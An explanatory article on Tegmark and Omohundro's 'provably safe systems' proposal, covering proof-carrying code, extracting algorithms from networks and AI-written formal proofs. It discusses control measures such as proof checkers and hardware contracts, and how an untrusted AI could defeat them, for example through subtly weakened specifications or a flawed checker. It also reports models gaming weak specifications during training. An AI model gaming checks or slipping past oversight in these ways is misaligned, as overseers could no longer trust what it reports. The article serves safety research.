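# Tegmark and Omohundro's "Provably Safe Systems" proposal: turning what neural networks learn into verified code

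## What did Tegmark and Omohundro propose?

"Provably safe systems" is a proposal for controlling advanced AI through mathematical proof. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set it out in *Provably Safe Systems* in September 2023. The proposal covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the superintelligent systems they expect to follow soon after. They want to use neural networks to discover useful algorithms, rewrite those algorithms as ordinary software that comes with a proof that it behaves safely, and build machines that run only such software.

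Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute and helped initiate its March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Omohundro ran a startup, Beneficial AI Research, according to The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*. The two came to the idea from different starting points. Tegmark's was "Intelligible Intelligence", a plenary talk at the 2018 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) on the theme that people should be able to understand what a learning system has learned.

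In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), Omohundro argued that rational autonomous systems can be dangerous because they tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate unless their designers take great care. He proposed using mathematical proof to ensure that they stay within limits. An excerpt from the same work, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), lists limits that early systems might provably obey: run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and self-improve only in ways that preserve the other limits. Each safe system would then help to build and verify a more powerful successor. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro compared this process to using a wooden form to hold up a stone arch until the arch can stand alone.

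In May 2023, Omohundro spoke at an MIT conference on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. By then, AI programs were proving theorems in large numbers. His summary of the talk, *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), describes existing alignment methods as important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. His joint paper with Tegmark followed four months after the talk.

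### Why training and testing seemed inadequate

AI companies mostly shape their models' behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training after the original training. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a model of what people prefer and use it to adjust the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think fine-tuning is worth doing, but object that it makes bad behaviour rarer without making it impossible. They cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that any process with this limitation remains vulnerable to hostile prompts.

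Rare failures matter so much to Tegmark and Omohundro because they adopt the "security mindset" of computer security, which assumes that a capable opponent is looking for the one remaining flaw. Here the opponent is a superintelligent AI or a person who has one. Fine-tuning also works only if the people who control a model choose to do it. When Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) leaked within a week, and an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want protection outside the model as well, in the laboratories, chips and vehicles through which an AI's computations could cause harm.

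Testing has a different weakness. It can reveal problems but cannot rule them out in cases nobody tried. A proof covers every case, and greater intelligence does not help a system get around it, since even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem.

### A sorting program and its proof

A *formal specification* states what a program must do, in a language a computer can reason about. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], a first attempt might require that, for every input, each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. This specification is too weak. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

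The empty-list program is a teaching example in *Week 7*, a chapter of a course that uses the proof language Lean. The cure is to demand also that the output contain exactly the numbers of the input, each as many times as before. Writing *s(x)* for the routine's output on the list *x*, the full specification is that for every list *x*:

- **Order:** whenever position *i* comes before position *j*, *s(x)ᵢ ≤ s(x)ⱼ*.
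- **Same contents:** for every number *k*, *count(k, s(x)) = count(k, x)*.

A program that always returns an empty list now fails on every input except the empty list. A program that reverses its input keeps the same elements, but it turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 3], which is not sorted.

Professionals make the same mistake. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of problems for AI systems that write programs together with their proofs, includes a task whose specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. The formula required that a number be in the output exactly when it both is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output always satisfies this formula, because no number is in the output or occurs once in it. A language model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

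Once the specification is right, a proof must show that the program meets it on every possible input. The University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a set of course notes, works through such a proof in Dafny, a language for writing programs alongside computer-checked proofs. The program is insertion sort, which sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the number where it belongs. If the routine works on all lists of some length, it also works on lists one number longer, because inserting the number keeps the sorted list in order, raises the count of that number by one, and changes no other count. Since the routine works on the empty list, it therefore works on lists of every length.

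### Who may write what

A *proof checker* is a program that takes a proof written in formal notation and tests whether every step follows the rules of logic. Tegmark and Omohundro let an AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". An AI with bad intentions gains nothing by submitting code that breaks the specification, because no valid proof exists for it and the checker rejects invalid ones. If the same AI also wrote the checker, the checker might contain a flaw that causes it to accept a particular false proof, and every later guarantee would depend on that flawed checker.

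Omohundro had illustrated the danger in 2013 with an attack described by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it planted a back door in Unix and copied the alteration into new versions of itself. Neither program's source code showed the change, so even a correct proof about that code would have missed it. Omohundro proposed starting with a checker short enough for people to inspect directly and building trust from there.

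This division of labour depends on proofs being far easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scale with a proof that splits into two halves. Searching for the whole proof at once means trying 2²ⁿ candidates, while searching for each half separately means trying 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With *n* = 20, that is about a trillion against about two million. The time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

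The paper's example of a small checker comes from Metamath, a language for formal mathematics in which every proof step substitutes symbols into an axiom or an earlier result. Raph Levien wrote a checker for it in about 300 lines of Python. Volunteers have independently written others, and five of them, each in a different programming language, routinely check Metamath's main library of more than 40,000 proofs. A bad proof would go unnoticed only if bugs in all five let it through. People would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof, which may be far too long for anyone to read.

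### From discovery to locked hardware

Software that comes with such a proof is *proof-carrying code*. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis, and early applications were modest, such as type safety (roughly, a guarantee that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to AI itself, along a path of three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
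2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Set a worldwide industry standard under which hardware and operating systems run only proof-carrying code, with specifications as strict as the risk requires.

Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks: finding an algorithm, writing a specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People traditionally did all four. By 2023 machine learning had overtaken people at finding algorithms for jobs such as translation and image generation, but those algorithms were inside neural networks that nobody could read. Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct the hard parts. Human programmers had done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with "gargantuan effort". The proposal relies on AI to do such work quickly and at scale.

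Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of writing specifications, with AGI helping them avoid leaving out anything they care about. A checker tests only whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification matches what its author intended, so an untrusted AI that wrote the specification could deliberately leave a gap that the check would not detect.

The code can come from a language model that writes it directly, or from a second AI that studies a trained network and extracts the algorithm it has learned. In either case, the code is deployed instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro predict that powerful deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They call this prediction controversial. They expect to lose little by leaving the network out, because they think networks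 owe their power to how well they learn and have no special advantage in running what they have learned. Tegmark still held this view two years later, in another talk titled *Provably Safe AI* (2025). He said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would send Bengio up to steer it, and they would instead ask for the code and verify it.

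The last step is hardware, because the earlier steps would achieve little if anyone could still run unproven software. *Provably compliant hardware* is built to act only when a formal specification is met. The paper's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) that executes only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* is the secure hardware within the device that checks a proposed action against a specification before the action happens. The name comes from blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction automatically once its conditions hold. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people create or change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure for amendments.

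A contract of this kind could also set an expiry date or a permitted location, or require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut the AI down. To deter people from prying the hardware open, the device would erase its own keys if its sensors detected tampering.

### Stopping a biological attack

Tegmark and Omohundro apply their scheme to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus and work out how to manufacture it. The terrorists hire a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the virus, release it over a city from AI-controlled drones, and then use AI accounts on social media to spread their message.

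Under the proposal, the terrorists would meet a check at every stage. The AI that designs biochemicals would only produce designs proven safe for humans. If the terrorists turned to another AI without that restriction, the GPUs in data centres would not run it because it would lack a safety certificate, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked these checks. If they obtained a design anyway, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones' control systems would not operate without their own proofs of safety. The propaganda accounts would fail without proof that a human was behind them.

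The strength of this arrangement is that the later checks do not depend on the earlier ones or on any AI being trustworthy. However, the paper does not say what the rules should be or specify what "safe for humans" means, as critics soon pointed out. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Peter McCluskey's review of the paper, Omohundro agreed that choosing the rules is "not at all trivial" and suggested starting with the ones people already follow. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has detailed rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and the first provable contracts would probably be machine-checkable versions of such rules.

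### Easier targets first

If the work were ordered by danger alone, it would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. But Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason to wait until somebody can formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". They name four areas where the requirement is much easier to write down and a proof would be immediately useful.

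Login security is the simplest case. The specification is that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, yet serious flaws keep turning up even in basic tools that administrators use every day. Blockchains are another case, because an AI that could break them could steal huge amounts of cryptocurrency. Engineers had made progress on verifying Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, but had not finished. For privacy, the proof would have to cover not only a messaging service's encryption but also features such as password resets and moving an account to a new phone. By November 2025 Tegmark was reporting work on verifying the messaging app Signal. Critical infrastructure has a poor enough security record that even modest guarantees would help. According to the paper, the code that guarded against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

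For policy, Tegmark and Omohundro take drug approval as their model. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe, which gives the industry a reason to pay for clinical trials. They want the makers of potentially harmful AI to carry the same burden, but enforced by chips that do not run code without a proof, rather than by inspectors. The comparison is loose, because a clinical trial yields statistics about side effects, not proof that harm is impossible. Tegmark came closer to what drug regulators ask for in the 2023 talk, when he said that AGI without at least "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures for how many patients will suffer side effects.

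## Can a network's learned algorithm be turned into verified code?

Before an algorithm learned by a neural network can run as proof-carrying code, someone has to rewrite it as ordinary readable code, a step called *extraction*. Tegmark and Omohundro expect extraction to reduce performance only slightly. They base this on how networks are trained.

A neural network is *differentiable*, meaning that a slight change to one weight changes its output slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the effect. Training uses this property to adjust all the weights together in small steps that reduce the errors. Python programs aren't differentiable. Changing one symbol may crash the program or do nothing, so a search has to go through candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with program length. Tegmark and Omohundro think differentiability helps only with learning. They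 regard a trained network as just one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation, so they expect no "performance hit" from replacing it.

The claim about learning is hard to dispute, but the claim about running proves less than it seems to. A trained network is already a program, a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic that could be written out in Python, though for a large model the code would contain billions of unexplained numbers. The proposal needs code whose structure makes a proof feasible, and differentiability gives no reason to think such code exists for everything networks can do. As evidence, Tegmark and Omohundro cite a finding that networks do worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation (estimating a function of a few variables between known points). People already had good algorithms for that task, but not for translation or conversation.

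*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) shows that turning a network into code can achieve little. Andric rewrote the layers of language models as large as Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights, in a simple format that a short Python interpreter can run. Each layer comes with a certificate recording how closely the new version matches the original on a set of prompts, and anyone can rerun the check. But Andric copied the weights unchanged, so the new version is as unreadable as the original. The certificates also cover only the prompts tested, and one GPT-2 experiment used two.

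### Two routes out of the network

In the first of Tegmark and Omohundro's two routes to verifiable code, an AI writes down what it knows. Human scientists do this when they turn their sense of how objects fall into equations, even though their brains are as opaque as any neural network. But humans are the only species that does this well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might have to reach AGI first. Some researchers think that would be too late.

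Tegmark calls the AI that studies the trained network in the second route an "AI neuroscientist". It has a large advantage over human neuroscientists because it can inspect every neuron and connection.

The first route had earlier been a source of worry, but by November 2025 Tegmark was hopeful about it. He conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what they know as provably safe code. He argued that cats can't code, while people can put "a modest fraction" of their knowledge into Python. He also gave recent scores for language models that write programs together with proofs.

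This evidence is weak. The comparison between people and other animals also caused the worry in 2023, and it is consistent with both readings. It suggests that the share rises somewhere between cats and people, but doesn't show how fast it rises or whether it keeps rising. The scores measure how well a model meets specifications it is given, which it could do by drawing on the human-written code in its training data, without exporting any algorithm of its own. Tegmark still treats the matter as unsolved. The abstract of his 2026 talk, *Neural network interpretability*, describes getting AI systems to "self-export" their algorithms into verified code as the ultimate challenge for interpretability.

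### MIPS

Tegmark's group tested the second route first. In February 2024, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), which turns small trained networks into Python programs automatically. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and carry forward a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that serves as memory. If *xᵢ* is the element at step *i*, the network computes a new hidden state *hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)* and then an output *yᵢ = g(hᵢ)*. The method has five steps:

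1. MIPS trains networks of increasing size until one of them gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then looks for the smallest network that can still do so, because a smaller network leaves less to explain.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, and training usually ends with an untidy one. MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as it can, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
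3. It looks for bits or integers in the hidden states. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which stand for two bits. For other tasks they form a stretched grid, and MIPS recovers the integers from the spacing. The points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, are each 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. The functions *f* and *g* are now lookup tables over bits or integers, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.
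5. It puts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

The simplification in step 2 can make a program much easier to understand. For example, the simplified program for adding up the last five numbers in a list stored those numbers and added them, whereas the unsimplified version was full of unexplained constants such as 190 and 480.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32. They also showed example lists to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked for a program; it solved 30. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, and only GPT-4 Turbo solved another 11. Michaud and colleagues made the comparison to see whether the two methods complement each other, and they say their benchmark cannot show that MIPS is better than language models.

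They also discarded every task that their networks had failed to learn perfectly, because they were studying extraction, not learning. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore covers only tasks that a tiny network had already mastered. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of just one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Even so, small changes to a task could make the method fail. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and it could extract the parity of the last three bits (whether their sum is odd or even) but not of the last four.

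Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons why MIPS failed. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy or distorted, which left a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, networks stored information in continuous quantities instead of bits or integers, and MIPS could not represent those quantities.

### Adding 3 and 1

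For binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the method that children learn at school: work through the columns from the right and carry when necessary. The program keeps a carry *b*, which starts at 0. In each column it reads one digit from each number, *c* and *d*, and applies two rules:

- The output digit is 1 if *b + c + d* is odd, and 0 otherwise.
- The new carry is 1 if *b + c + d* is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise.

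In binary, 3 is 011 and 1 is 001. With the lowest digit first, the program does this:

| Column | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry in | Total | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output digits, read from the bottom row up, are 100, which is 4.

To prove that the program works for all inputs, one needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Let *Sᵢ* and *Tᵢ* be the numbers formed by the lowest *i* digits of the two inputs, *Oᵢ* the number formed by the first *i* output digits, and *bᵢ* the carry at that point. Then:

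*Oᵢ + 2ⁱ·bᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ*

At the start, both sides of the equation are 0, so it holds. In each column, the total *b + c + d* is between 0 and 3, and the two rules split it exactly into the output digit plus twice the new carry. Both sides therefore grow by *2ⁱ(c + d)*, so the equation still holds. After two columns of the example, the output is 0 and the carry is 1, so the left side is 0 + 4 and the right side is 3 + 1.

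Michaud and colleagues wrote their proof by hand, translating the Python program into Dafny and adding invariants that describe the carry in terms of the previous column's digits. Dafny then confirmed that the program's output always matches Dafny's built-in addition of ten-bit numbers. The Dafny listing is 113 lines long, compared with 11 for the Python program. The proof covers only inputs of exactly ten digits, and both the program and the built-in addition drop any carry out of the last column. There are about a million pairs of such inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all, so exhaustive testing would have given the same assurance. The invariant above is more general because it holds for any number of columns.

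Tegmark had already presented the adder in December 2023 as a "toy example" of why the plan is "not actually impossible", and he used it in a TED talk the same year. He said the proof showed that the algorithm correctly adds "any numbers whatsoever". The algorithm does, but the published Dafny proof covers only numbers of up to ten digits.

The proof covers only the extracted program, not the network. For Tegmark and Omohundro's purposes this is an advantage, because nobody has to trust the extraction. If MIPS had extracted a program that added incorrectly, Dafny would have rejected it. But this safeguard requires a specification, and for addition everybody already knew one. Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a reply to the TED talk, asked how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already knowing what adding correctly means. Mayer accepts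 that a specification is usually much shorter than the program, and that people can write one for a chess player or a theorem searcher. Writing one is difficult for real-world tasks, which include most of what people want from a powerful network.

In the 2023 talk, Tegmark also suggested that researchers could move the facts stored in a large language model into a database, leaving only its algorithms to prove things about. He predicted that this remaining part will be small because the vast majority of the model's trillion or so parameters will turn out to store facts. His group had found a map of the world inside the language model Llama 2, along with a representation of which sentences the model treats as true. These findings show that the model stores facts, but not what fraction of its parameters does so or whether the facts can be cleanly separated from the algorithms.

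### From recurrent networks to transformers

Language models are *transformers*, a type of network in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. Transformers often store many features in the same numbers, which makes the clean clusters that MIPS relied on harder to find. Some researchers respond by changing the transformer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built one from parts that each do one simple job, such as fetching a number from another position or doing arithmetic on two numbers. Training gradually settles exactly what each part does, and a program then translates each part into about a line of Python. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both attempted, and it also handles continuous quantities, which MIPS could not.

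In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined an earlier design of this kind and found that readable code can still be wrong in ways that tests miss. One extracted program was supposed to report how often each number occurs in a list. It scored 100% on sampled tests but failed on a list of seven 4s. The code counted to seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had the answer seven, so the program could not give that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which were then all correct on all 335,922 possible inputs (lists of up to seven values, drawn from six symbols). They could check every input only because there were so few.

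Their results on addition bear on the claim that a network can be replaced without losing performance. One partly trained network got 90.50% of sums completely right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%. The loss came from forcing the network's graded choices into all-or-nothing ones. Better training data eventually raised the accuracy of the finished version to 76.30%, which is still poor for addition. Textbook problems usually have a good program, and an eleven-line one adds perfectly, but training did not find it.

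Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with ordinary transformers trained in the standard way. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language that describes what transformers do. The translation is exact provided that one internal scaling operation can be simplified, but it is very long. They then deleted every part that made almost no difference to the output and tried to replace the rest with standard operations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines and the final program had three. The final program counts how often each character appears and picks the most frequent. MIPS had failed on a very similar task because of continuous quantities.

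The method worked mainly on networks that had learned to handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained transformers that could do this on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and extraction worked for all eight but failed for the other three. Results were similar but weaker for formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), where extraction worked for 9 of the 14 that the networks had learned in this general way. Their explanation is that a network that generalises has often found a simple algorithm, whereas one that doesn't may be using a complicated set of shortcuts that no short program can reproduce. If so, better extraction tools won't help with networks that don't generalise.

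The extracted programs are also only approximate. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, and they prove nothing about the rest. The largest of these networks had four layers, and no other work discussed here has obtained readable code from a bigger ordinary transformer. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think language models may contain small programs for particular jobs, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

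Another approach is to prove things about the network directly, without extracting its algorithm. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of how a network works internally to prove a minimum level for its accuracy. Hadad and colleagues found parts of networks that provably match the whole network's behaviour across a continuous range of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both kinds of work are still limited to small models because the proof techniques are hard to scale.

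### The unproven network in the training run

Even if extraction worked perfectly, someone would still have to train the original network, which means running it. Peter McCluskey objected in 2023 that this seems to conflict with the rule that powerful chips run only proven code. If the rule applied to training, nobody could create the networks that are supposed to learn the algorithms. If it didn't, an unproven and possibly very intelligent system would be running on the hardware the rule was meant to protect.

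McCluskey thought one solution might be training software that comes with a proof that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the safety-checking process. He did not know how to build this, but he wasn't willing to bet that a future AI couldn't. It would also slow development, because engineers could not experiment freely with a network to find out why a proof had failed.

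In his reply to the review, Omohundro stressed that proof checking lets people use code from untrusted AIs. That leaves open how to contain a capable network during training, before there is any code to check.

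## Was the bet on AI-written proofs right?

A short program can check a proof quickly, so the plan depends on how fast an AI can find one. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro treated this as a search through an exponentially large space of possible continuations, like Go and chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered. They suspected that automated theorem proving, the search for proofs by computer, was where several other AI fields had been around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them. They were right about mathematics, but the evidence for software came later and is still partial.

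Tegmark and Omohundro's own evidence came from Metamath's library of formal mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020, and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search proved 82.6% in 2022. The best result before GPT-f was 21%, according to Tan's 2026 MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, which Tegmark supervised. Meta's program began at 65.4% and gained the rest by learning from each new proof it found. People had already proved all these theorems, so the scores measured how far AI had caught up with them, not whether it could prove anything new.

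### Splitting a proof in half

Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to speed up the search for proofs by dividing each proof into parts. Their example is splitting a proof in half. For a proof of 40 symbols with two possible values each, this replaces one search through 2⁴⁰ candidates with two searches through 2²⁰ each, but only if the statement that the first half should prove is already known.

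The argument depends mainly on having a correct halfway statement. A program that has to guess it may waste two full searches, or 2²¹ candidates, on every wrong guess. After 2¹⁹ such guesses (about half a million), it has tried 2¹⁹ × 2²¹ = 2⁴⁰ candidates, which cancels the saving. With a correct statement after every symbol, 80 candidates would be enough, but anyone who could supply all those statements would practically have the proof already.

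So dividing the proof helps only if something is good at choosing intermediate statements. Tegmark and Omohundro thought language models would be good at this, and that the choice would be easier for proofs about programs. Good programmers have some argument in mind for why their code works, and they already break large programs into small functions. In a loop, the intermediate statement is the invariant. Tan describes a Dafny program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* and must return *n(n + 1)/2*. The programmer adds the invariant that after *i* passes the total is *i(i + 1)/2*, and Dafny does the remaining algebra.

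Tan also tested the idea on *vericoding*, in which an AI writes both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. On a small set of Lean tasks, a language model solved 46.2% when it only retried after each error message, and 69.2% when added software split proofs into subgoals and repaired failed attempts. Splitting and repair also solved seven of 42 tasks on which earlier attempts had failed.

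### Twelve thousand specifications

The 2023 figures were all about mathematics. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues released *A benchmark for vericoding*, which contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for programs written in Rust).

Each task consists of a specification with blanks where the program and proof should go. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, as the adder that MIPS extracted does. After the model fills in the blanks, a script checks for cheating, such as the use of the Lean keyword *sorry*, which makes Lean accept a missing proof. The proof checker then runs. If either step fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts in total on most tasks. Bursuc's team used commercial and open models with no special training.

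The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Bursuc's team also returned to DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs for which the AI only has to supply what Dafny needs to prove them correct. The reported success rate on DafnyBench rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96%.

All of these 2025 figures pool several models, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single models did noticeably worse:

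| Test | Best single model | Its score | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and proof in Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Program and proof in Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Program and proof in Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Proof only (DafnyBench) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 96.8% |

Pooling is reasonable for some purposes. A proof's validity doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so a company could run nine models on a task and keep any answer that passes. But the 68% from 2024 was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, so the like-for-like improvement is from 68% to 89%, which is still fast progress for little more than a year.

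The models usually had no trouble writing the program, but the proof was hard. Dafny uses an automatic solver for routine reasoning, so the model often needs to supply only a few well-chosen hints. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the argument itself, and Bursuc's team suspected that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. In Verus, proofs also have to account for machine arithmetic, in which a number can grow too large for the space reserved for it.

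### Small programs and weak specifications

Most of these tasks require a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines. Scores fell sharply on the 62 tasks closest to cryptography, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers. Even with ten attempts per model, the models together solved 48.4% of them in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

The benchmark also supplies the specifications, and some of them are poor. When Bursuc's team read a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two other benchmarks. They give the example of a program that should decide whether a list was sorted and then rotated. A draft specification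 required only that the list have this property whenever the program answers "true", so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it.

Feng and colleagues catch such mistakes by testing the specification before any code exists. For a few inputs with known answers, their software checks that the specification accepts the right answer, then searches for a wrong answer that the specification also accepts. Like other testing, this can miss mistakes, but it takes little effort.

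Tan rewarded a model for writing Dafny programs that passed verification, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that gain came from programs that exploited weak specifications and didn't do the intended job. After he removed the faulty tasks and let the model make several attempts with feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. This matters for a scheme that lets untrusted AI write the code, because ordinary training pushed the model towards exploiting gaps in the specifications even though it had no plan to deceive anyone.

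### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics moved much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully written out in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The publication Understanding AI reported that month that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

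Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. They give their reasons in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The 17 million lines compile without errors. Dozens of people repeated this and obtained the same raw proof.
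3. The final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement and not something that merely resembles it. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own checker accepted the proof, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they ran in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof has 175,187 modules and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker verified all of it in less than 28 minutes.

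This case is an excellent demonstration of the 2023 argument. An AI helped find a proof that no person could read in full, yet people had good reason to accept it within a day because they only had to understand the statement being proved and the proof checkers.

### What carries over to software

The length of proofs had been one of the main obstacles to verifying programs. Tan reports that proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code they cover, and that large projects often take experts years. An AI that can produce millions of lines of valid proof largely removes that obstacle.

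Software proofs are also shallower in one respect than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Programmers can usually say roughly why their program works, and the proof has to fill in a great many details, whereas nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, let alone why.

But Alpöge started with a single statement that mathematicians had long agreed on. A large program has many parts, each needing its own specification, and those specifications have to fit together. Lean also has far more formalized mathematics than verified software. Feng and colleagues put Mathlib at more than 210,000 theorems, whereas Tan describes the stock of verified code as orders of magnitude smaller. Programs also change, so their proofs may need repair after every update, whereas a theorem stays proved.

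By April 2026, there were signs that AI could handle more than single functions. A general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem is useful, but it doesn't establish that the library makes files smaller, because a program that copied its input unchanged could also satisfy it.

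### How much people have to trust

Tegmark and Omohundro used Metamath's 300-line checker to show how little software people would need to trust. AI now writes proofs in languages that require more trusted code. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports over 1,000 lines in the core of one independent Lean checker, and over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A careful team can still inspect that much code, and running several checkers, as was done for the Riemann proof, reduces the risk further.

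Dafny and Verus instead translate a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass those to a solver. A bug in either the translator or the solver could let a wrong program through, and both are much larger than a minimal proof checker. In the 2025 benchmark, AI scored highest in one of these two languages and lowest in Lean, which requires trusting less software.

Proofs about real programs also depend on a description of how the computer behaves. If that description is wrong, the program can fail even when every step of the proof is valid.

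### Signal Shot

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro named messaging privacy as one of the easier targets. In April 2026, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the organisation that develops Lean launched Signal Shot, a public project to prove Signal's encryption secure. According to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*, the proof is meant to cover both the protocol's design and the code that people run. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, called the project a "public moonshot" in his slides for a Paris meeting that month (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*).

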